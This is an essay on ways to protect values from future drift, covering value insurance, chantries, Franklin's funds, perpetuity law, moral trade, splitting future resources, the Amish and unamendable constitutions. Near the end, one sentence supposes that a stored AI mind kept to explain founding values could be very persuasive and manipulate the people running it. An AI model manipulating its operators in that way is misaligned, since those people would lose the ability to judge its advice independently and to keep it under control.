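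Suppose a share costs $100 and traders think the event has a 5 per cent chance. Workers could buy the first claim for about $5, and investors could buy the second for about $95. If machines take the jobs, the workers hold shares worth many times what they paid and can sell them to live on. Otherwise, the investors earn a little more than they would from ordinary shares. Workers would switch to claims with later dates as the first date approached.

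Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1 per cent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That covers only one year's wages. Someone who expected never to work again would need about $600,000 to draw $30,000 a year at a 5 per cent return, and insuring that amount at the same odds would cost $6,000 a year.

The same method could in principle insure a value. For example, someone who loves the Welsh language could buy claims that pay out if it nearly dies out, and leave them to a trust that would use the money to keep the language alive.

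| | Fire insurance | Hanson's job insurance | Value insurance for Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured event | The house burns | Machines take most jobs | Later people stop caring about Welsh |
| Trigger | An inspector finds fire damage | Labour force participation falls below 10% | A census finds that under 5% of people in Wales speak it |
| Payer | An insurer, from other owners' premiums | Investors who bet against the event | Investors who bet that Welsh will last |
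| Payout | Money to rebuild | Shares to live on | Money for teachers, books and an archive |

If the chance of the event were 10 per cent, £100,000 of these claims would become about £1 million of shares for the language when the event happened. Saving £100,000 in the same shares would provide a tenth as much.

Any such contract has to meet four conditions. Someone must be able to verify that the trigger has occurred, the payer must still exist and be willing to pay, the money must be able to serve the old values, and the enforcers must uphold the contract after their own values have changed.

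### Measuring whether people still care

A language is one of the easier things to insure because people can count its speakers. The share of people in Wales who said they spoke Welsh fell from about 44 per cent in the 1911 census to about 18 per cent in the 2021 census. Even so, the trigger in the table differs from the insured event. People might love Welsh but speak it badly, or keep speaking it out of habit without caring about it. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, the risk that a policy pays when there is no loss or fails to pay when there is one.

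The mismatch is far worse for a value such as family honour. A contract that paid out when people stopped making offerings at household shrines might pay while family members were still devoted to one another. If it paid only when people stopped favouring their relatives at all, it would probably never pay. The buyer would have to decide in advance which form of the value to protect, and she might not know.

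A population statistic is hard for one policyholder to fake. *Toward Livelihood Insurance* discusses a proposal by the economist Robert Shiller for insurance that would pay restaurant workers, for example, according to how they were doing as a group. A worker couldn't collect more by turning down shifts. Similarly, if value insurance paid according to a population statistic, a believer couldn't trigger a payout by announcing that she had lost her faith.

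Investors with a lot at stake might still try to influence the statistic. If 5.1 per cent of people spoke Welsh, those who had bet on its survival could profit by paying for evening classes, which would help the language, or by paying people to tick a box on the census form, which wouldn't. Officials might also drop the census question once few people cared about the answer. A contract could name a substitute measure, but somebody would have to keep collecting that too.

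### Losses that strike everyone at once

Fire insurance works because houses mostly burn at different times. Suppose an insurer covers a million houses, each with a 1 per cent chance of burning this year. It expects 10,000 claims, and if the fires are independent, the actual number will typically be within about 100 of that. But if the risks are correlated, the typical deviation in a large pool is roughly

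number of policies × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*c*)

where *p* is the chance of a claim and *c* is the correlation between any two policies. With a correlation of only 0.1, the typical deviation rises from about 100 claims to about 31,000, three times the expected total. Selling more policies then hardly reduces the risk per policy. At a correlation of 1, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and loses everything in the other.

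Values spread by imitation and upbringing, so they tend to fade for many people at once. This roughly fits what Cutler and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms*, call a "common-risk cataclysm". In such a cataclysm, a risk that affects very many people worsens slightly, and the expected losses become too large for insurers to cover. One of their examples is courts beginning to award more money for the same injury, which is itself a change in norms.

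Insurers usually leave this kind of risk with their customers. Car insurers can pool individual crashes, but they can't pool a general change in how courts treat drivers, so they reset premiums every year and drivers bear the cost of the change. Someone who insured her language one year at a time would have the same problem. Her premium would rise after each survey that showed decline, and by the time the language was close to dying, the cover would cost nearly as much as it paid. Hanson's method of switching to later dates has this weakness too, so a buyer who wanted protection from slow decline would need a very long contract from the start.

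Insurers seldom offer open-ended cover of that kind. Cutler and Zeckhauser report that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) immediately stopped covering terrorism after terrorists bombed London in 1992. In *Barriers to Insurance Innovation*, Molk argues that insurers need global reinsurers to take on any sizeable risk, and that these reinsurers are reluctant to cover new kinds of risk.

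For over forty years, insurers have judged new risks by the Berliner framework, a list of nine criteria for whether a risk is insurable. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2025 assessment found that generative AI failed three of the nine and had trouble meeting five more. Value change would probably do no better. Under the framework, for instance, losses should be largely independent and common enough for insurers to estimate how often they occur. The cover should also be consistent with society's values, but a payout for value change would come due when society's values had moved against it.

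### Finding someone who will still pay

Investors can solve part of this problem by putting up the money in advance. When they buy a catastrophe bond, a separate company holds their money as collateral, and they receive regular payments in return. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the collateral. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI disasters, but warns that such a disaster would probably also push down the price of AI shares. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on financial markets.

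People who fear opposite changes could also insure each other. For example, a religious charity and a secular one could each put £1 million into a pot. If most of the country is religious in 2100, the secular charity gets the whole £2 million, and if most of it is secular, the religious charity does. At even odds, each charity's expected payment equals its stake. Both could still prefer this to keeping their money, because each would be paid when its cause had less support and needed the money more.

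The trade would still offend some believers, who might see it as betting on the defeat of their own faith, much as early critics of life insurance thought the buyer was profiting from death. The winners would also have to let a large sum go to a cause that most people had rejected, so both sides would need to hand over their stakes at the start. But someone would then have to keep the money safe until 2100.

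### What the payout could buy

Compensation makes little sense when the insured person will be dead. A payout would have to support the value itself, and money can do that better for some values than for others. A fund can pay people to copy manuscripts, repair temples and teach a language. It can pay for a choir, but it can't restore a village where people sing together because they enjoy it. If a Chinese merchant left money for offerings at his family's graves, his trustees could pay a stranger to burn the incense, but the stranger wouldn't be honouring his own ancestors.

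In a 1977 paper on irreplaceable goods, Philip Cook and Daniel Graham showed that a rational buyer insures until another pound would be equally useful to her whether or not the loss happens. If her house burns down, money becomes more useful because she needs a new one. If her child dies, money may be no more useful than before, or even less, because nothing she could buy would make up for the loss. By this reasoning, insurance suits values that money can still support after most people have abandoned them, such as love of an old literature, but is poorly suited to a spontaneous custom.

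The price of help changes too. When few people go to church, a trust can buy a church building cheaply but may struggle to find a priest. So a buyer who knows what will become scarce might do better to secure it early than to save cash. Someone insuring a language, for example, could record fluent speakers while there are still plenty of them.

Money can also do harm if people see it as the price of giving in. Ginges and colleagues surveyed settlers and refugees, who grew angrier when a peace deal added payments for the loss of something sacred. An insurer who promised believers a cheque if their faith collapsed might anger them too. A promise to keep their shrine open would probably offend fewer of them, even if it cost the insurer as much.

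Mowshowitz objected that people with job insurance would still suffer if mass unemployment transformed society for the worse. Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people were insured. His answer is plausible for lost wages, because insured people can pay their rent and keep shops in business. It works less well for values, because a thousand separate funds for family honour wouldn't create a society in which families honoured one another.

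### Enforcement by people with new values

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether others share their values and too little about law. In his conversation with Aaronson, he said that someone moving abroad should ask whether the country has stable laws and respects property. Aaronson replied that to a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s, a country's laws might have looked acceptable, but she would have been wise to look at its culture as well, because law and culture change together.

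The chantries of medieval England closely resembled value insurance, and their history supports Aaronson. Medieval Catholics believed that prayers could shorten a dead person's time in purgatory, where souls suffered before reaching heaven. Wealthy people therefore endowed chantries, funds that paid priests to say masses for the founders' souls, often forever. Chantries passed three of the tests for a long time. Anyone could check whether a priest was saying the masses, the endowed land produced rent to pay him, and a mass said for wages counted as much as any other.

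Then England's rulers became Protestant. In 1547 Parliament dissolved more than two thousand chantries on the ground that belief in purgatory was superstition, and the Crown took their property. The founders all lost their masses at once, whether they had given land two centuries earlier or died the year before. Some of the money later supported grammar schools, which the new rulers thought a better use.

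An AI trustee like those Forethought describes might stay loyal to its founder for much longer than a priest or a lawyer would. But officials could still take its assets unless it had the power to resist the government.

### Franklin's two funds

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on terms meant to last 200 years. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years. He calculated that this remainder would grow to £4,061,000, which the city and its state would divide.

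That sum was worth about $18 million at the exchange rate of Franklin's day. In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. The plan depended on a steady supply of suitable borrowers, but apprenticeships dwindled as factories spread. Boston's managers put much of the money into a life insurance company that also managed investments, and in the twentieth century Philadelphia lent to home buyers. Franklin's descendants tried to claim the Philadelphia fund around 1890 and lost.

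In the end Boston's money supported a technical college, and Philadelphia's helped pay for scholarships. Franklin would probably have approved of both. His funds show that city officials can keep roughly to a dead man's wishes for two centuries, through a civil war and two world wars. But Americans never stopped admiring thrift and practical education, so the funds don't show whether officials would have kept to his wishes if those values had been lost.

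George Peabody's gift is similarly limited as evidence. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) introduces him as a philanthropist whose help with housing for poor people in Britain has outlived him by more than a century. But Londoners still think that poor families should have homes, so the gift doesn't show whether money can protect a value that people no longer hold. Successful funds also attract more attention than the many that trustees wasted or governments took.

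### How long the dead may control money

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to limit how long an owner could control property after death. The traditional rule voids a conditional gift unless the condition is certain to be met or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. A man could not leave a house "to whichever of my descendants is first to speak Welsh", because that descendant might be born three centuries later.

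Wellington Burt, an American lumber baron who died in 1919, used almost all the time the rule allowed. His will postponed the division of most of his fortune until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime. Twelve descendants shared about $100 million in 2011.

A private contract on values in the year 2225 would therefore have been void in most common-law countries a century ago. Several American states have since relaxed or abolished the rule, and English law now allows private trusts to run for 125 years. Charitable trusts can last indefinitely, so someone who wanted to protect a value would usually try to set up this kind of trust. The value would first have to count as charitable, which is easier for a language than for one family's honour.

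The law can limit how much even a permanent charity saves. In England, a new charitable trust can generally accumulate its income for only 21 years unless a court or the regulator allows longer. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5 per cent of their investments each year. If such a foundation earned 5 per cent a year and the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the foundation would stay the same size, but its share of world wealth would fall to about a four-hundredth of its starting level in 200 years.

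Other rules encourage charities to save. Donors can typically deduct a gift from their taxable income at once, however long the charity waits to spend it. Galle (2016), in *Pay It Forward?*, reports that American foundations and similar bodies held about $1 trillion in investments and spent only a tiny fraction each year. Galle regards the delay as a problem because urgent needs go unmet in the meantime. Relying on the deduction is also a weakness for value insurance, because other taxpayers help to pay for the fund and their representatives can withdraw that support when they no longer like its purpose.

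Hanson compared future people to grandchildren who ignore our instructions about the property we leave them, and said he would not mind much. Mowshowitz said there was a broad range between being sad about what a grandchild did with the money and wishing the grandchild had never been born. The legal limits reflect an old compromise on this question, which lets people bequeath their property without controlling it forever.

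### How courts redirect a charity

When a charity can no longer carry out its purpose, a court can order it to pursue a similar one. Lawyers call this power *cy-près*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, courts could use it only when the original purpose was impossible, illegal or impracticable, but many American states now also let them use it when the purpose has become wasteful.

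Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. By the time his trustees came to court, the country had abolished it. In 1867 the judges redirected the money to educating and supporting freed slaves, and Jackson would very likely have agreed. But they refused to uphold his bequest for a campaign to give women the vote, a cause that had not yet won, because they held that changing the law was not a charitable purpose.

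Stephen Girard's money still educates poor children at his school in Philadelphia, but judges and trustees have overruled his restrictions on race and sex. In 1831 he left most of his fortune to educate "poor, white, male orphans". In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the city board in charge could not turn away Black boys. A Pennsylvania court then replaced the board with private trustees, who kept excluding Black boys until a federal court stopped them in 1968. The school admitted girls in 1984.

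Almost everyone now thinks the courts were right about Girard, which makes enforcement hard to defend. A legal system strict enough to protect an unpopular language from later majorities would also have protected Girard's whites-only school. Supporters of value insurance could reply that courts should block only terms that harm others. That rule would protect archives and rituals better than beliefs about who deserves rights, but later judges would decide what counts as harm.

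Courts don't redirect money left for one purpose just because someone proposes a better use for it. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left a fortune to help people in Marin County, a rich area of California. When it grew from about $10 million to several hundred million, the foundation in charge asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, and the court refused in 1986.

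### Saving while others spend

The economist Philip Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, asks how quickly a donor should spend if she cares as much about future people as about present ones. She would still discount the future a little, because a disaster might make her money useless or somebody might seize it. In the simplest version of the standard economic model, she spends a share of her fund each year equal to her discount rate. At a rate of 2 per cent a year, she commits 63 per cent of her original fund, plus the interest it earns, to the first fifty years, compared with 22 per cent at a rate of 0.5 per cent.

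Other donors strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose a ministry and a foundation both want to support Welsh, and the ministry is less patient. If the foundation gives £1 million to Welsh schools this year, the ministry may give £1 million less, leaving this year's total unchanged. The foundation can do more by investing its money and paying for schools later, once the ministry has spent its own. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that in the simplest settings more patient funders spend nothing early on and less patient funders spend nothing later. Less patient funders also gain a first-mover advantage, since the ministry can spend its whole budget now, knowing that the foundation will fund the schools later.

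In an earlier paper, Trammell adds that the patient donor often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to pay the others to follow the timetable she prefers. The less money she has relative to them at the start, the larger her proportional gain, with no upper limit. He concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

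This resembles insurance for a value that is still popular. While many people will pay for Welsh schools, an extra donor makes little difference, so she can save her money for a time when nobody else will pay. But Trammell's funders differ in how patient they are, and he doesn't assume that the impatient funders will turn against the cause and try to take the patient funder's money.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that the people a donor wants to help could invest the money themselves. If she gave $10 billion to poor people today and they put it in an index fund that earned 7 per cent a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. They could also spend it sooner if they needed it more then. This is a strong objection to a fund for reducing poverty, since poor people can judge what they need. It is weaker against value insurance, which exists because later owners of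 the money may not want to spend it on the founder's purpose.

Donors who accept Trammell's argument can already give to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, run by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions the fund and warns that such funds have their own risks.

### Two hundred years of compound growth

How large those risks are determines whether a long-lived fund is worth having. Suppose it earns a return *r*, the world's wealth grows at a rate *g*, and each year there is a risk *h* that someone seizes the fund or its trustees divert it to another purpose. If the fund spends nothing and all growth is continuous, then after *t* years

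chance that the fund still serves its purpose = *e*^(−*ht*)

expected share of world wealth ÷ starting share = *e*^((*r* − *g* − *h*)*t*)

With a 5 per cent return and 3 per cent world growth, the results after 200 years are:

| Yearly risk of seizure or diversion | Chance that the fund still serves its purpose | Expected share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 20 times |
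| 1% | 14% | 7.4 times |
| 2% | 1.8% | The same |
| 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.37 times |

At a risk of 0.5 per cent, the fund is more likely than not to fail, but its expected share still grows 20-fold because the share would be 55 times as large as at the start if the fund survived. A philanthropist who wants to do as much good as possible on average may accept that gamble, but someone who wants to be fairly sure that an archive will stay open would prefer a smaller amount that is likely to last.

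She could divide her money between ten funds. If the risks were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 99 per cent. But ten chantries in England would all have lost their land in 1547, so ten funds under one government may be little safer than one. Funds in ten countries would be safer, as long as the countries' values didn't change together.

The yearly risk probably also rises as a fund grows. At these rates, a fund that began with a ten-thousandth of the world's wealth would own all of it after about 460 years if nothing went wrong. Politicians would step in long before then, as they have over much smaller fortunes. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left about £600,000 to accumulate until all his sons, and all the grandsons and great-grandsons alive at his death, had died. People feared that the fortune would become dangerously large, and in 1800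 Parliament restricted future arrangements of this kind. But after decades of lawsuits and poor management, Thellusson's heirs received little more than the original sum in 1859.

The most damaging assumption for value insurance is that the risk of losing the fund doesn't depend on whether the value fades. People are most likely to seize or divert a fund when they no longer share its purpose, which is when the founder would want it to pay out. Suppose there is an even chance that Welsh will fall out of favour within 200 years, and that the fund has a 64 per cent chance of surviving if people still care about the language and a 10 per cent chance if they don't. Its overall chance of survival is still 37 per cent, as in the table, but it would fail nine times out of ten if Welsh fell out of favour, the situation it was meant for.

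## Protecting values by dividing the future or setting places apart

People who hold a value could try to secure a share of the future to run themselves, rather than leave money to trustees who may stop caring about its purpose. The share might be a valley, a legal exemption or, in the most ambitious proposals, a galaxy. Someone has to enforce the arrangement, even after the stronger party's values have changed. It may also bind people who never agreed to it, which would make it a small form of value lock-in.

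### Trade between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties hold different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has persuaded the other.

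Even people with opposing goals can benefit from a trade. For example, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a campaign, hers against gun control and his for it. Since their gifts would largely cancel out, they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two campaign gifts as worth a net $500 to their own side, so they should trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

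Voters have made similar deals. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of minor candidates in close states with supporters of major candidates in safe ones, so they could swap votes. But in 2012, a site meant to cancel out opposing political donations closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. The two friends can ask each other once a year, and either can end the deal at any time. Strangers could each put down a deposit they would lose by cheating. But no contract can settle what Paul would have done without the deal. He may not know himself, and it gets harder to judge the longer the deal lasts.

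Some moral views also make people poor trading partners. A person who cares only about consequences may think it wrong to keep her side of a deal once she has what she wanted, if nobody can enforce the deal and cheating won't harm her reputation. Someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner.

All the traders in these examples are alive at the same time. A woman who fears what her great-grandchildren will care about can't bargain with them, but she can bargain with people who hold rival values today. Both sides then have to hope that their heirs will keep the agreement.

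### What a guaranteed share is worth

Suppose two groups each have an even chance of gaining control of everything, and the winner would leave the loser with nothing. They could agree beforehand to split everything equally. Let a group's satisfaction be 0 if it has nothing and 1 if it has everything. Whether the groups should split depends on how satisfaction rises with a group's share, *x*.

| How satisfaction rises | Value of the gamble | Value of an equal split |
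|---|---|---|
| With the square root of the share (√*x*) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| In proportion to the share (*x*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the square of the share (*x*²) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The square root describes the satisfaction of people whose most important wants take few resources to meet, such as a family that mainly needs a home and some land. A quarter of the resources gives them half of their maximum satisfaction, so they should prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the gamble. People whose satisfaction rises in proportion to their resources, such as those who want as many happy lives as possible, need at least half. If one group of each kind meets, both do better than with the gamble under any split that gives the second group between 50 and 75 per cent. At 60 per cent, the second group's satisfaction is 0.6 and the first group's is 0.63.

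Two groups of the second kind gain nothing from splitting unless fighting would destroy some of the resources. If it would destroy a tenth, the gamble is worth only 0.45 to each group, so they should split. The people in the bottom row, who think one unbeliever spoils the whole world, would rather gamble.

Groups also have to agree before the outcome is clear. If two groups of the square-root kind have a 90 and a 10 per cent chance of winning, the stronger should accept any share above 81 per cent and the weaker any share above 1 per cent, so the weaker group could secure up to 19 per cent. If the chances are 99 and 1 per cent, it could secure at most about 2 per cent. Once the stronger group is certain to win, it has no selfish reason to offer anything. People who want to protect a declining value in this way should bargain while it still has a real chance of winning.

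### Earth for some, the other galaxies for others

Groups gain the most from dividing the future when they want different things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want an ordinary kind of utopia, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible across the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. There are about 20 billion of these galaxies, so the minority would lose almost nothing by giving up one.

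*Stratified Utopia* gives a simple example of dividing the future between two groups. One values everything near Earth 100 times as much as everything far away, and the other has the opposite preference. If they divide both regions equally, each gets half of what it would value in total. If each takes the region it prefers, each gets 100 points out of a possible 101, or 99 per cent. The essay extends the idea to a series of shells around the Earth, with familiar human life in the innermost ones and stranger ways of life further out.

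Groups that seem alike may gain less from making deals with each other than groups that seem very different. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have little to offer each other. Either could make a deal with people who care mainly about the environment. Groups can also share resources when a single society can serve the aims of both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

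Some aims conflict however much space there is. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* described one person who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering and another who thinks life in an environment run by AI would be torture. The reply was that people who want to end suffering in nature usually care about the total amount of suffering, so they would care much more about distant galaxies. This reply doesn't help when people want the same small place. For example, some Jews would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple in Jerusalem, and Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed the al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

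The convenient division between near and far may not last either. Forethought points out that very rich people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may start to want things without limit, such as more galaxies than their neighbours own. People who reflect with the help of AI might also come to care about total quantity. If either happened, the Earth's inhabitants would want resources that their ancestors had almost entirely given away.

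Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable agreements possible, and such an agreement would hold each side to the deal. It would lock in the borders but not what people did within them. Without one, the stronger side could change its mind and take the rest, unless territory in space turned out to be easy to defend. *Stratified Utopia* puts the chance that such a division would last, once made, at only 30 per cent, and the chance of the outcome as a whole at about 5 per cent.

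The essay also proposes "firewalls" to stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones. Otherwise, ordinary concerns might seem trivial to people in the inner shells, and people in the outer shells might try to convert them. But people who don't know that other ways of life exist can't consent to staying away from them. The essay acknowledges that the arrangement would be unfair, because people in the inner shells would generally have worse lives, and suggests moving them outwards when they die if they would have wanted it. That would compensate them, but only after someone else had kept them ignorant for their whole lives on Earth to protect the values they lived under.

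### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to threaten one another. In an example from Forethought, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, gives her some of his resources. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Even a few threats that people carry out could cancel the benefits of trade. Suppose a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does 100 times as much harm as the good done by a unit spent well. If people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, the harm would slightly outweigh the good from the other 99 per cent. People with scruples would also be at a disadvantage, because they might give in to threats without making any.

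Ord considers a milder version of the problem, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried, because people would stop offering to pay if their offers made things worse. That answer doesn't work as well for threats, since Bob never offered to pay.

Giving every group its own territory could make the danger worse, because Alice would have somewhere to carry out her threat. An authority like the nightwatchmen could forbid this, but it would need power over every territory, and groups afraid of the authority might refuse to join. Forethought is not sure that the parties could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

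### How the Amish have stayed Amish

A guaranteed share protects a group from outsiders, but its children may still abandon its values. The Amish are Christians who travel by horse and buggy and mostly speak a German dialect at home. They have dealt with both dangers while living in two of the world's richest countries. The *Amish Population Profile 2026*, from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017.

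At least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as young adults, but the population would not have kept growing without large families. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff (2025), in *Amish fertility in the United States*, estimate that Amish women have just over six children on average, compared with about 1.66 for American women in general. If a couple has six children and 85 per cent of them stay, about five people replace two. If couples had only 1.66 children, the church would shrink by about 30 per cent each generation at the same retention rate. At six children per couple, it would shrink only if more than two-thirds of them left.

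The Amish may not keep their high birth rates. Stone and colleagues find signs that some married women in less strict groups limit how many children they have, but no such signs among women on farms without telephones, who probably belong to the strictest groups. The Young Center estimates that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At the growth rate since 2017, doubling would take about 22 years, and at the latest year's rate about 28. A single year's figure may be unreliable, but Hanson's forecast of an Amish future relies on a doubling time of 20 years.

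Stone and colleagues describe how the Amish take part in the market economy and use modern medicine, but largely avoid mass media, smartphones and higher education. Each congregation of 20 to 40 households sets its own rules, which members usually review twice a year. In Amish directories that record telephones, slightly over half of the people had none. Members who want different rules can move or found a new settlement, and Amish families founded 43 in the past year. So the Amish have preserved the habit of deciding together what to allow, more than any fixed set of customs. Few outsiders join, and many groups shun members who leave, with varying strictness.

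This success doesn't show that their values would survive in every child who was free to choose. Amish children usually leave school at about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school longer. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court had hardly considered what the children wanted. A teenager has a legal right to leave the community, but leaving is very hard when she has little schooling and would lose much of her family's company.

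### Living by permission

The Amish also depend on people who don't share their values. They refuse to fight, so outsiders serve as the soldiers and police who protect their farms. According to EBSCO's *Amish Culture*, the law exempts them from military conscription, from having to attend school until the age of 16 and from Social Security, the American system of state pensions. The majority can grant these exemptions partly because the Amish make up only about 1 in 900 people in the United States and Canada. If they made up a fifth of the population, exempting them from conscription could leave the army short of recruits.

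A dispute in New York shows how an exemption can end. In 2019 the state stopped letting parents refuse school vaccinations on religious grounds, and in 2022 it fined an Amish school $20,000 (WKBW, *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case*). Amish plaintiffs sued. In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against them again because it found that the vaccination rule, unlike the Wisconsin law, did not interfere with children's religious development. They have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. *Round Two for Religious Freedom* (Siri, 2026), written by one of their lawyers, presents it as a test of whether the country still tolerates the Amish faith. But New York did not single out the Amish, and measles has been spreading in Amish communities and elsewhere. Most people might continue to tolerate the Amish but become less willing to accept risks to other people's children.

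Rulers have broken much firmer promises. In 1800 Tsar Paul I of Russia promised the Mennonites, a religious group closely related to the Amish, that they would never have to serve in the army. In the 1870s his grandson Alexander II introduced general conscription, and about a third of Russia's Mennonites left for North America. The government let those who stayed work in forestry instead of serving in the army, but this arrangement ended under Soviet rule.

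Land set apart for a group is not safe if a stronger party comes to want it. In an 1868 treaty, the United States set aside a reservation for the Sioux that included the Black Hills, which are sacred to them, and promised that no one could take the land without the consent of three-quarters of the adult Sioux men. After prospectors found gold, the government collected signatures from about a tenth of them, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of about $106 million. The Sioux have refused the money, which has grown with interest to well over $1 billion, because they want the hills back.

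The Mennonites did better than the Sioux because another country was willing to take them in. Amish families can likewise leave a state whose laws they can't accept, and their settlements are spread over 33 states and three Canadian provinces. A world government would remove that protection, even if its founders had promised every community a home.

### Clauses that no majority may change

Some countries have tried to bind later majorities by writing values into constitutional clauses that cannot be amended. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that about one in six constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had such a clause, compared with over half of those adopted since 1989.

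Germany has the best-known constitutional clause forbidding certain amendments. In March 1933 the German parliament voted, by the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments, to let Hitler's government make laws by itself. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to make this impossible. Article 79 forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity, or the principles that make Germany a democratic and social federal state under the rule of law.

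The Federal Constitutional Court enforces the article, so the protection depends on how committed its judges are to it. In 1970 the judges ruled, by five votes to three, that the article allowed an amendment letting the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned and without ordinary judicial review.

Honduras shows what can happen when politicians control the judges. Its 1982 constitution barred presidents from serving again and made that rule unamendable. In 2012 Congress, under the leadership of Juan Orlando Hernández, replaced four of the five judges who heard constitutional cases. In 2015 the court set the rule aside without any change to its wording. Hernández, by then president, won a second term in 2017.

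Honest judges can also change what a clause means. In 1957 Germany's constitutional court upheld the criminal punishment of sex between men. Sixty years later, Germany let same-sex couples marry. The guarantee of human dignity was the same in both years, but Germans understood it very differently. The clause preserved the name of a value but left much of its content open, which is more reassuring to people who want later generations to revise their values than to people who fear drift.

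A clause that fixed more content would have been worse if that content was wrong. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In early 1861, Congress approved an amendment meant to stop any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. If it had been ratified and enforced, it would have protected slaveholders' values from the majority that ended slavery four years later.

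Germany's clause carries less risk of this kind because much of what it protects is the public's ability to change its mind, as in MacAskill's lock-in paradox. Article 146 also provides for the Basic Law to lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Legal scholars disagree about whether the protected principles would bind whoever drafts that constitution.

### Keeping records, or minds, for later

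People can also let a value die out and preserve what others would need to revive it. An archive needs little from the majority, because people who have forgotten a collection have no reason to destroy it. In about 1945, farmers near Nag Hammadi in Egypt found a jar of Christian writings, many of which the church had condemned as heresy. Someone had probably hidden them in the fourth century or soon after, and they had survived for about 1,600 years without a trustee, court or army to protect them.

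Copies are no use if nobody can understand them. Hundreds of the Incas' knotted-cord records survive, but scholars can read little in them beyond the numbers. An archive therefore needs dictionaries, recordings and explanations of what its makers take for granted. Someone preserving family rites would have to record the words and gestures, and also why a son would feel ashamed if he left them out.

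Even then, later people have to want what the archive contains. Scholars have studied the Nag Hammadi texts closely, but few people have adopted the beliefs in them. By contrast, the Wampanoag people of Massachusetts have revived their language, Wôpanâak, after more than a century without fluent speakers. In 1993 Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman, began to reconstruct it from documents including old deeds and a Bible printed in 1663. Her daughter grew up speaking it. The revival depended on these records, and also on people who still thought of themselves as Wampanoag and wanted their language back.

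An archive can last a long time before such people appear. Suppose that in any century there is a 2 per cent chance that some group will revive a value and a 1 per cent chance that its last record will be lost. The chance of revival coming first is about two in three, though the wait would typically last thousands of years. Keeping more copies in more places would improve the odds, as would making later people more curious.

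A stored mind, of the kind that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose for interpreting an institution's founding values, could do more than a book. It could answer questions, teach a ritual and explain why people had cared about it. It could also be very persuasive, so the people running it would need protection against manipulation. The mind might also need protection from them. If it could suffer, waking it would bring back a person who loved a community that no longer existed and had nobody to share that love with.

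The people who find an archive can read it and decide not to revive the value. An archive is therefore the least like lock-in of these arrangements, and the least useful to someone who wants a guarantee. It would suit a society in the middle of a long reflection, which could reconsider values that earlier generations had dropped by accident. It would also preserve values that people had good reason to abandon. For example, a careful archivist of the American South would have to keep the arguments for slavery along with the spirituals that enslaved people sang.
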